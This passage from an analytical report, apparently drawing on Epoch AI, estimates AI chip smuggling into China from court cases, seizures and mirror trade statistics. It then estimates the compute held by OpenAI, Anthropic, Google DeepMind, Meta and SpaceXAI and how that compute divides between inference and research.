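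Reuters has also reviewed internal records of $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts for Nvidia hardware. One order was for 440 Blackwell systems at $1.52 billion, or about $3.5 million each, which is the price of a 72-chip rack. If each system was a rack of that size, the order was for almost 32,000 chips. But the records also cover deposits, data-centre agreements and loans, so dividing $13.3 billion by the price of a chip would not give the total number of chips. *Nvidia AI chip deals worth $13.3 billion linked to Alibaba subsidiary* (More) points out that the documents contain no evidence that hardware reached China. Many of the deals may have been for remote access, which is a separate part of China's compute from smuggled chips.

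The server maker Gigabyte confirmed on 30 November that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data centre was one it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. It traced the rack by serial number, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The find is better evidence than an advertisement or a missing entry in an inventory, but it accounts for only 180 H100e. The rack may also have entered China in 2026, after the period Epoch's estimate covers.

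Several other cases are too recent for that estimate. In October American prosecutors charged the owner of Earthmade Computer with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers through Malaysia and Singapore, but he has not been convicted. Singapore has charged four people and four companies with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. According to Outlook India, Singapore doesn't enforce unilateral American export controls, so a conviction there could prove that a company lied about its customer without proving that the servers went to China.

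Seizure figures are easy to misread as evidence of how many chips reached China. AP's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that customs officers stopped 30 servers worth about $12 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October. Officials linked them to a network behind at least five attempts worth over $25 million in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. The seized servers don't belong in a count of chips that reached China, and Epoch AI excludes attempts known to have failed. Dividing the amount seized by the total smuggled would give an interception rate, which could be very low even if investigators eventually discovered most of the smuggling.

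### Comparing two countries' trade records

Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on indictments or sellers. When a server goes from Malaysia to China, Malaysia should record an export and China an import. Comparing the two records is called mirror statistics.

In September 2026, Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

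Smuggling could produce a gap in this direction because importers and exporters face different risks. Lawyers told the *Financial Times* that companies in China may legally receive restricted Nvidia chips if they pay the import tariffs, according to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. The Chinese importer therefore has little reason to hide the servers, but the exporter in Malaysia does have a reason, especially since 2025, when Malaysia began to require permits to export or transship advanced American AI chips. The servers seized in October were falsely declared as electrical components, so Malaysia would not have recorded a server export if they had got through.

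The $3.2 billion gap corresponds to roughly 180,000 H100e at the prices and mix in the Supermicro case. If importers declared the higher prices that buyers pay in China, it would be closer to 140,000, based on the *Financial Times* figures. These figures are between a fifth and just over a quarter of Epoch's median, and they cover only one country's trade. That makes a total of several hundred thousand H100e more believable, but the gap can't be added to the other estimates because it could include the Supermicro and Megaspeed chips.

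Gaps like this also have innocent causes, and some can be large:

- Importers usually record where goods were made, while exporters record where they are going. If a factory in Malaysia sells servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, which sells them on to Shanghai, Malaysia may report an export to Hong Kong and China an import from Malaysia.
- Goods that pass through a free trade zone may never appear in the transit country's ordinary trade figures.
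- The two customs offices may classify the same shipment differently, for example as complete computers in one country and as parts in the other.
- Import values normally include freight and insurance, and export values don't.
- A shipment that leaves in December may arrive in January.

The last two are much too small to explain a sixfold difference over two years. The first could explain a lot of it, since Malaysia has a large electronics industry. If the gap in servers suddenly widened when export controls tightened, while the gap in other electronics stayed the same, that would be much stronger evidence of smuggling than the two-year total.

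Smuggled chips are hard to count in trade data because customs codes group AI servers with laptops and other computers, so a "server" in the data may contain no AI chips. CNAS also cites reports of smugglers relabelling shipments as tea or toys, which would keep them out of both countries' server statistics.

Large shipments to Malaysia aren't by themselves evidence of smuggling. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The whole two-year gap of $3.2 billion would equal less than two months of deliveries from Taiwan at the March 2025 rate, so Malaysia could have sent that much in servers on to China and still kept most of what it received.

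### Shipment and procurement records

Some researchers look for individual chips instead of comparing totals. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. They paid about $1.7 million, or $30,000 per chip. The chips were usually a small part of a contract with a little-known supplier.

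Epoch estimates that smugglers moved 280,000 chips in 2025. At that rate, about 140,000 would arrive in half a year, which is 2,500 times as many as these 56. Most of the rest would have gone to private companies, whose contracts don't appear in government procurement records. The 56 chips show that restricted hardware reaches public institutions, but they don't help much in estimating the total.

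The same study found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, so the total depends heavily on that day's records. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) describes an earlier search that found six shipments worth $642,060. The two searches cover some of the same routes, so they may have found some of the same shipments.

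C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Other data support this, since the 50 shipments C4ADS found amount to 0.4% of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian server statistics. The search counts only chips named in a document, so a smuggler can avoid being counted by writing "computer parts" on the form.

Even a shipment record that includes the chip's name can be misleading. Some chips travel from Taiwan to Vietnam for testing, so a shipment on that route may be ordinary. Onward shipments to Hong Kong are harder to explain as testing, but some of the most valuable records lack weights, freight costs or insurance, which casts doubt on their other details.

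## Estimating how much compute each AI developer uses

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so they hardly appear in the ownership data. Google and Meta own millions of H100e, but their AI labs share them with advertising and recommendation systems and, at Google, with cloud customers. Counting every Google chip as Google DeepMind's would overstate that lab's compute about threefold.

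Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers have for research, training and inference. It counts chips as used if they are operational and available to the developer, so a developer that rents 10,000 H100e and leaves a tenth of it idle still counts as using all 10,000.

### OpenAI's power disclosures

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its total capacity for each of several years. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), gave 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. Epoch AI treats these as year-end figures for IT power.

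OpenAI mostly rents its compute under multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI keeps its old chips and that each year's added power runs the mix of Nvidia chips sold around that time. The 1,300 MW that OpenAI added in 2025 could have run about 900,000 H100s, or enough Blackwells to match the computing power of about 1.6 million H100s. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI added the equivalent of about 1.36 million H100s.

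| End of year | Power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 384,000 | 640 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million | 916 |

OpenAI's power grew 9.5-fold in two years while its compute grew about 17-fold, because newer chips do more operations per watt. Both growth figures are imprecise. If OpenAI rounded to the nearest 0.1 GW, its power in 2023 could have been anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, and its power could have grown anywhere from 7-fold to 13-fold.

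Nvidia's annual report provides a weak check on the estimate for OpenAI. Nvidia wrote that an "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. This is almost certainly OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e would be about 13% of everything Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which fits the description, but Nvidia gave no percentage.

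### Converting spending into chips

The other method starts from what a developer pays for cloud computing:

$$\text{H100e} = \frac{\text{annual rate of spending}}{\text{price per H100e-hour} \times 8{,}760}$$

A year has 8,760 hours. Spending has to be measured at its annualized rate on the date in question, which is much higher than the year's total when spending is growing quickly.

The Information reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. If spending grew smoothly, its annual rate at the end of 2024 was about $4 billion. Epoch AI thinks growth was probably faster later in 2025, which lowers the estimate to $3.58 billion.

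Epoch AI uses a price of $1.95 an hour. The price of renting an H100 for one year fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024. Anthropic probably paid less than that, since it signs longer contracts and uses cheaper chips from Google and Amazon, but its reported spending may include costs other than chips.

$$\frac{\$3.58 \text{ billion}}{\$1.95 \times 8{,}760} \approx 209{,}000 \text{ H100e}$$

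The 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000. Using the 2024 total of $2.5 billion instead of the year-end rate would have given only 146,000.

Epoch AI has also applied this method to OpenAI, which reportedly spent $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025.

| End of year | Power method | Spending method |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

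The two methods agree well for 2025. For 2024, the spending method gives about a third more. Rounding can't explain this gap, because it could change the 0.6 GW figure by at most 50 MW, or 8%. The gap would disappear if the 2024 price were a third higher. It most affects the estimate of growth in 2025, which is 4.5-fold by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method. Epoch AI prefers the power method because it needs fewer assumptions.

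The agreement between the power and spending estimates for 2025 is also slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the two aren't fully independent. OpenAI didn't specify whether its gigawatts were IT power or included cooling. In its May 2026 essay, Epoch AI interpreted them as IT power, partly because the industry usually quotes IT power and partly because this brings the result closer to the spending estimate.

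### Anthropic at the end of 2025

The estimate that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of power at the end of 2025 comes from a competitor, OpenAI, in a memo to investors. OpenAI was promoting its lead in compute at the time, as taekim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, so it had a reason to give a low figure for Anthropic. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

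It then splits the power between Amazon's Trainium2, which provides about 754 H100e per megawatt, and everything else, which provides about 977. With 52% of the power going to Trainium2, the average is 865 H100e per megawatt and the total is 1.19 million H100e. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

Anthropic's statements support a large Trainium2 share. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was using more than a million of these chips. They would draw about 0.87 GW and provide about 656,000 H100e. The model implies roughly 820,000 Trainium2s four months earlier, which is consistent with that figure because more came online in early 2026.

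The reported spending is harder to reconcile with the memo. Anthropic spent about 42% as much as OpenAI in 2025, but the memo put its power at about 74% of OpenAI's. Anthropic's cheaper chips could help explain the gap, and so could growth late in the year. The prospectus for its stock market listing now provides evidence of late growth. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. If the total for the year was $6.8 billion, it spent nearly twice as much in the second half as in the first.

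The filing doesn't give gigawatts or a breakdown by chip, but it allows a rough estimate that doesn't rely on OpenAI's memo. Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6 billion in the second, which matches the filing's $8.95 billion for the half-year. It was therefore probably spending at an annual rate of around $11 billion at the end of 2025. That amount would rent about 940,000 H100e for a year at $1.34 an hour each, the price Epoch AI uses for Meta's cloud contracts in 2025.

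This is within Epoch AI's interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million but below its median. To match the median, Anthropic would have had to pay about $1.06 an hour, which is plausible for a fleet with so many Trainiums and TPUs. So OpenAI's memo doesn't appear to have greatly understated Anthropic's capacity, and 1.4 GW may even be a little high.

### Dividing Google's and Meta's chips

For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owned at the end of 2025. Allowing for installation time, about 3.4 million were running. Google's finance chief said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025, so Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share of each half separately:

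$$3.42 \text{ million} \times (0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.57) \approx 1.58 \text{ million}$$

The 35% is DeepMind's share of the cloud half, which contains chips rented to outside customers such as Anthropic and chips running Gemini for paying businesses. Epoch AI expects Gemini to use less than half of these chips, because Anthropic leads the business market and probably used less than 1 million H100e for inference across all its customers.

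The 57% is DeepMind's share of the internal half. That share includes research, the Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google Search, whether or not DeepMind's staff run them. Advertising, translation, maps and many other services use the rest.

Both percentages are mostly guesswork, with intervals of 20–61% and 40–81%. The best evidence for a high internal share is an expense that Alphabet, Google's parent company, describes as mainly shared AI research. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025, nearly as much as OpenAI's entire research budget, and Google pays much less per chip. But the figure also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy.

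SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40% of all Google's compute, which would be 80% of the internal half. That would leave very little for consumer products and advertising, so either the estimate is too high or it doesn't measure compute in the same way as Google's finance chief. (It isn't clear whether her "half" refers to power, dollars or operations.)

DeepMind's interval is wide mainly because of this division. Even if we knew that exactly 3.42 million H100e were running, a share of 32–67% would give DeepMind anywhere from 1.1 to 2.3 million.

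The estimate for Meta is similar, except that Meta has no cloud customers to subtract. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 1.7 million were running. Epoch AI attributes about half of those to Meta Superintelligence Labs, with an interval of 33–81%, and calls this range "pretty rough". The other half runs recommender systems for posts and advertisements.

Early in 2025 Meta said that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business rather than generative AI. This is compatible with the laboratory getting most of the new chips, because core business also includes spending unrelated to AI. Suppose 70% of capital spending went to AI and 51% went to the core business. If the 30% unrelated to AI was all core spending, recommenders took the other 21%, which is less than a third of the AI spending. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 put the recommenders'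 share of Meta's GPUs at 50–60%, and SemiAnalysis assigned about half of the year's additions to the laboratory.

Meta also rents some chips. CoreWeave, for example, agreed to supply it with about $2.3 billion of computing a year. But in early 2026 only two customers each provided more than 10% of CoreWeave's revenue. These were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, so Meta was still paying at most $800 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that Meta rented about 91,000 H100e at the end of 2025, with a 25% chance that it rented none.

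### The five developers compared

The 2025 figures below are from the Epoch AI launch announcement of September 2026, and the 2024 figures are from its documentation.

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
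| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because nearly all its compute was in the two Colossus data centres, and before 2026 it didn't share them with anyone. The documentation gives a slightly higher median of 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. That estimate includes a one-in-three chance that part of the second phase of Colossus 2 was running by the end of the year.

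The ranking is only partly reliable. OpenAI almost certainly had more compute than Anthropic, since both estimates depend on similar reasoning about power and OpenAI had raised about 50% more money that year. But DeepMind could have been well ahead of OpenAI or behind Anthropic.

### Models served through another company's cloud

Customers can also use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Anthropic pays for the chips that run its models there and records all the revenue. Until 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue from its models hosted by Microsoft and didn't pay for the chips.

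Epoch AI assigns compute to developers according to the companies' accounts. It therefore counts chips that run Claude in Amazon's cloud towards Anthropic's total, but probably doesn't count chips that run GPT in Microsoft's cloud towards any developer in the table. Microsoft may have used up to about 435,000 H100e to run GPT in its cloud, equivalent to about 25% of OpenAI's total compute.

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's compute use from financial figures. In 2025, Anthropic paid cloud companies $360 million as their share of revenue. If that share was 20–40%, customers who bought through them spent $0.9–1.8 billion. Epoch AI settles on roughly $1 billion and estimates that serving these customers took about 10% of Anthropic's compute.

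These chips are easy to count twice. In May, Epoch AI wrote that including models hosted by cloud companies would raise Anthropic's total by roughly 25%. Its September documentation assumes that Anthropic's figures already include those models, so adding 25% to the 1.19 million in the table would probably be a mistake. Adding Google's compute to Anthropic's also counts some chips twice, because Anthropic rents some of its chips from Google.

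Counting Microsoft's chips as OpenAI's has become harder to justify. Since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosts.

### Who uses the rest of the world's compute

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. That was 38% of the 16 million running worldwide, assuming a one-quarter lag between sale and deployment.

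With a two-quarter lag, the world total falls to 12 million. Fewer of Google's and Meta's chips would also have been running, which reduces the five developers' total to about 5.6 million, or 47% of the world total. Without adjusting those two companies' estimates, the share would appear to rise to 51%. OpenAI alone used 11–15% of the world's running compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 18–24%.

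So more than half of the running chips were probably doing something else. With the one-quarter lag, that is about 9.9 million H100e, and the estimates in this and earlier sections account for some of it:

| Likely user | H100e |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies, on the chips they own | about 1 million |
| Meta's recommender systems | about 830,000 |
| Google's internal services outside DeepMind | about 740,000 |
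| Microsoft, running OpenAI's models | up to 435,000 |
| No estimate | about 7 million |

Epoch AI suggests that the last row may include smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), and AI for images, video, biology and robotics. Microsoft and Amazon also develop their own models, and no public estimate exists of how much compute they use for this. Some of the chips may be idle.

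The leading developers' share is probably rising. Their combined compute grew more than fourfold in 2025, compared with about threefold for the world's stock. If a group has a share $s$ of world compute, and its compute grows by a factor $g$ a year while the world's grows by a factor $w$, its share after $t$ years is

$$s \times \left(\frac{g}{w}\right)^t$$

If $s$ is 20%, $g$ is 4 and $w$ is 3, the share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five years. After that, the group could hardly grow faster than chip production. Both rates come from only a year or two of data, so this is not a forecast, but it illustrates how quickly the room for growth could run out.

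### Changes in 2026

Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. The total for 2023 was $433 million. OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

Converting these sums into chips is harder than it was for 2025, because prices have risen and vary much more between contracts. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, $40 billion a year would rent 3.4 million H100e. But Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October for 110,000 GPUs. If these are Blackwells, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, and $40 billion a year would rent only 1 million H100e. Anthropic's average price is probably well below Google's, since it signed many of its contracts earlier,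 but without that average, its spending gives only a rough estimate of its compute.

Some outside analysts expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 GW of power each by the end of 2026. Epoch AI thinks that would give them about four times as much compute as a year earlier.

Commitments to future capacity are a poor guide to how much compute a developer uses now. In September, Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reported that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. Tom's Hardware later added up the deals named in the prospectus and got about $800 billion. Much of this capacity doesn't exist yet. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes a goal of "securing" 10 GW in the United States by 2029, about five times what OpenAI had running at the end of 2025.

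SpaceX shows how much the compute a company owns and the compute it uses can diverge within a year. By mid-2026 it had about 1.4 million H100e in Colossus 1 and 2, but it had rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, leaving at most about 1.1 million for SpaceXAI. Anthropic's payments are due to rise from $1.25 billion a month to about $3.1 billion, with full delivery expected in December. The higher payment would rent roughly 940,000 H100e at the price Google pays. Epoch AI's forecast for Colossus 2 implies that SpaceX will own about 2.1 million H100e by early 2027. Subtracting the chips rented to Anthropic, Google and a smaller customer would leave SpaceXAI with only about 800,000, not much more than it had at the end of 2025.

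Reuters reports that Anthropic is shifting from renting compute only through clouds towards dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly. An analyst who looks only at cloud spending could therefore miss a growing part of the company's compute.

### Chinese developers

The user estimates don't cover any Chinese developers. Epoch AI considers the leading ones relevant but started with the American companies it knew better. The spending method could work for at least two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, because their stock market filings disclose enough for Epoch AI to separate compute from other costs. DeepSeek hasn't published comparable accounts, and ByteDance and Alibaba, like Meta and Google, also need chips for their other businesses.

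The national totals limit how much compute any one Chinese developer could have. Chinese companies had roughly 1.6 to 3.4 million H100e at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. A single Chinese developer would have needed 18–38% of that to match SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American developers. That share seems too large for a company like DeepSeek, though perhaps not for ByteDance or Alibaba.

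Revenue also suggests that Chinese developers use much less compute to serve their customers. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But Chinese companies often charge less or give their models away, so their share of the world's inference is probably larger than their share of revenue.

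## Separating inference from training and research

On any day in late 2025, OpenAI was using some of its 1.74 million H100e to run ChatGPT and others to develop its next model. Estimating the split is hard, partly because "inference" can mean either a type of computation (any use of a model that leaves its parameters unchanged) or the business activity of serving customers. Much of a developer's internal computing is inference only in the first sense.

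Reinforcement learning is the clearest example of a training run that includes inference. A model writes many attempts at a problem, which is inference. A program scores them, and the developer then adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely, which is training. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, because so much of it is inference. At the midpoints of those ranges, reinforcement learning would take two thirds of the chip time in a run that divided its operations equally between the two stages.

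It is more useful to sort compute by its purpose:

| Category | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Final training runs | Every stage of training a finished model, including the text it writes during reinforcement learning |
| Other research | Experiments, failed runs, tests of models, and running models to generate training data |
| Internal use | Staff and their AI agents using finished models for the developer's own work |
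| Customer service | Answers for paying and free users |

Training and other research make up research compute, while internal use and customer service make up inference compute. Some cases are awkward to classify. If an engineer asks an agent to write and launch an experiment, generating the agent's tokens counts as internal use and running the experiment counts as other research. Fine-tuning a model for a paying client counts as customer service, even though it changes the parameters. So does generating a summary above Google's search results, even if the user didn't ask for one.

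The category can also depend on whose compute an analyst is counting. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. This was internal use if they used Meta's own models, but if they used another company's model, that company was serving a customer and Meta's chips weren't involved.

These choices can more than double the inference share. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress, projects how a leading developer would divide its compute once AI does much of its research. Running the AI researchers takes 5–10%, generating data 20% and experiments 35%, with about 20% each for training runs and outside customers. Customer service is therefore a fifth of the total. Adding the other two uses in which a finished model is running gives 45–50%, even before counting the inference within reinforcement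 learning. (These are projections, not measurements.)

### Company accounts

Company accounts are the best evidence on the split because a developer has to pay for its chips whether it uses them for inference, training or research. The even split for OpenAI in 2025 is based on reported spending. Epoch AI attributes about $8 billion of the company's $16.3 billion in cloud computing spending to research. According to Epoch AI, research took the larger share in 2024, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs.

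To separate final runs from other research, an analyst can estimate what a known run cost:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak rate} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3{,}600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. A run of $10^{26}$ operations on H100s, at 25% of their 16-bit peak, takes about 112 million chip-hours, or $225 million at $2 an hour. The cost would be $375 million at 15% utilisation and $160 million at 35%. OpenAI would have needed about 35 runs at $225 million each to spend $8 billion, so an error of this size in one run's cost hardly affects the estimate for other research.

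Other developers' accounts are harder to interpret. Epoch AI says that most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training. SpaceX's stock market filing shows that its AI division's spending on infrastructure and cloud computing rose by $1.44 billion for research and $412 million for serving customers. GPU depreciation rose by another $1.67 billion, which Epoch AI doesn't divide between the two. Research makes up 78% of the increase if depreciation is excluded, and could be anywhere from 41% to 88% if it is included. The division also includes the social network X, which has its own serving costs.

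Google divides its compute evenly between cloud and internal use, but each half can include both inference and research, so the division doesn't show how much goes to each. Alphabet's $16.8 billion expense, mainly for shared AI research, is a better clue. If half of that paid for compute at just under $1 per H100e-hour, Google DeepMind had about a million H100e for research, a little over 60% of its estimated total. Epoch AI thinks a million may be too high.

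Even OpenAI's even split depends on what its accounts include. Adding the chips on which Microsoft ran OpenAI's models, at the high estimate of 25% of OpenAI's fleet, would raise the inference share from 50% to 60%:

$$\frac{50 + 25}{100 + 25} = 60\%$$

Anthropic's accounts already include chips of this kind, so comparing the two companies' splits without adjusting for this would make OpenAI look more focused on research than it is.

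The split in spending matches the split in chips only if inference costs the same per H100e-hour as training and research. A developer that trains on new chips and serves customers on cheaper, older ones would have a larger share of its chips on inference than its spending suggests. No developer in these estimates reports internal use of its models separately, so that use could be counted in the research budget or spread across every department that uses them.

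### Counting tokens

If a company discloses how many tokens its models process, an outsider can estimate the chips needed to process them. For each token, a language model does about one multiplication and one addition with every parameter it uses:

$$\text{operations} \approx 2 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

Many models use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time.

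Suppose a developer processes 10 trillion tokens a day with a model that has 100 billion active parameters. That takes $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations. If an H100 runs at 10% of its peak 8-bit speed, the developer needs

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{24}}{1.979 \times 10^{15} \times 0.10 \times 86{,}400} \approx 117{,}000 \text{ H100s}$$

The arithmetic is simple, but an outsider rarely knows any of the inputs except the number of tokens. The next table shows how the result changes when the inputs are varied one at a time and then together.

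| Assumption | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| Base case | 117,000 |
| 30 billion active parameters | 35,000 |
| 300 billion active parameters | 351,000 |
| 5% of peak speed | 234,000 |
| 50% of peak speed | 23,000 |
| Most of the input already stored | 27,000 |
| All the low assumptions together | 1,600 |
| All the high assumptions together | 702,000 |

Each new request in a long conversation or coding session repeats the earlier text, so the provider can store the results of reading that text instead of computing them again. Epoch AI assumes that a typical coding request has 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, and that 80% of the input is already stored. Under these assumptions, only 6,000 of the 26,000 tokens need the full calculation, although a published token count may include all of them. Stored text still takes some work to use, because the chips have to fetch the saved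 results from memory.

The right utilisation figure depends on how many people use the model at once. Reading a prompt keeps the processors busy, but writing is slowed by having to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each new token. In Epoch AI's example, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips runs Kimi K2.6, whose parameters take up 500 GB. Each fetch takes about 0.87 milliseconds, so writing a 1,000-token answer for one user takes at least 0.87 seconds, but the same fetches can serve hundreds of users at once. In this idealised calculation, the rack's output stops rising at about 870 users, when the processors are fully busy.

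Epoch AI compared its calculation with 111 test runs of a closely related model and found that the calculation overestimated output fivefold on average, though by less at high volumes. After fitting the calculation to the tests, Epoch AI estimated that a rack could produce 400,000 tokens a second when each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

That result implies a utilisation far above the 10% in the base case. The rack processes 3.6 million tokens a second, counting both input and output, which by the formula above is about 65% of its peak 8-bit speed. The percentage is this high partly because the rack does most of the arithmetic in a faster 4-bit format. A real service has quiet hours, older chips and customers who pay for quicker answers, so its average utilisation must be lower, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

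The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. This omission matters mainly for long requests. By Epoch AI's estimates, the world's Blackwell chips could process about 180 billion tokens a second in requests of 9,000 tokens, but only about 65 billion in requests of 129,000, so each token in the longer requests takes almost three times as much chip time. As customers switch from chatbots to coding agents, which make longer requests, the same number of tokens requires more computing.

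### What the published token totals count

Google publishes two series of token counts. One covers all its products, and the other covers only customers who use its models directly through an API, the interface that lets other companies' software call a model. The figures come from Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), Google's *Q4 earnings call*, PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*, Pichai's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), and the Indian news site ETV Bharat.

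| When reported | All products, per month | API customers, per minute |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 980 trillion | – |
| October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion | 7 billion |
| Early 2026 | – | 10 billion |
| April 2026 | – | 16 billion |
| May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion | – |
| July 2026 | – | 22 billion |
| October 2026 | – | 32 billion |

Seven billion tokens a minute is about 307 trillion a month, so API customers accounted for just under a quarter of Google's tokens in October 2025. Their share was about 22% in spring 2026. Most of the rest came from Google's own products, such as Search. Both counts probably include input as well as output, and neither shows the size of the models used. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, calls the smaller Gemini Flash models the "workhorse" series, so the average model used may be much smaller than Google's best.

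In May, Epoch AI wrote that the number of tokens Google processes had been growing about tenfold a year. The growth from 980 trillion in July 2025 to 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026 is closer to fourfold a year, and API use grew between four- and fivefold in the year to October. These rates aren't much higher than the 3.4-fold annual growth Epoch AI estimates for the world's capacity to run models, so the case for a coming shortage is weaker than Epoch AI's tenfold figure suggests. But Pichai said in July that Google was still short of supply, and the token totals don't show how much longer requests have become.

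China's National Data Administration publishes a national figure for daily token use. TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025) gives 100 billion tokens a day at the start of 2024 and more than 30 trillion by the end of June 2025. The Fujian provincial government (2026) reports just over 1 trillion a day at the start of 2025 and 100 trillion at the end. Zhu's *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months* reports that the rate passed 140 trillion in March 2026. In July an official institute was still citing the March number, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026).

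These figures don't fit well with the official total for 2025. GMT Eight's *Explosive Token Growth Signals New Stage for China's AI* (2026) puts it at about 21,100 trillion tokens, or an average of 58 trillion a day. If daily use rose in a straight line from 1 trillion to 30 trillion in the first half of the year, it would have had to average almost 100 trillion in the second half to reach that total. Either use more than tripled right after June, or the annual survey included tokens that the daily figures left out. None of these reports separates input from output tokens, or explains how the agency treats tokens that companies generate for research.

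OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a company-wide token total for 2026. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites an early 2024 claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day. That figure is too old to use for the present fleet, and it counts only generated tokens, so it can't be compared directly with totals that include input.

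The token method can convert these totals into rough numbers of chips. Google's 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month is about 43 trillion a day. Processing them with a model of 100 billion active parameters at 10% utilisation would have required 500,000 H100e, about a third of what DeepMind had at the end of 2025. With 10 billion active parameters, it would have required 50,000, or 3%. Google's disclosures are compatible with both estimates, so little can be inferred from them about how DeepMind divides its chips.

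Processing China's 140 trillion tokens a day on a model like Kimi K2.6 would take about 520,000 H100e at 10% utilisation. That is 15–33% of the 1.6 to 3.4 million H100e that Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025. The share used for inference is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out recommender systems and models that make images and video.

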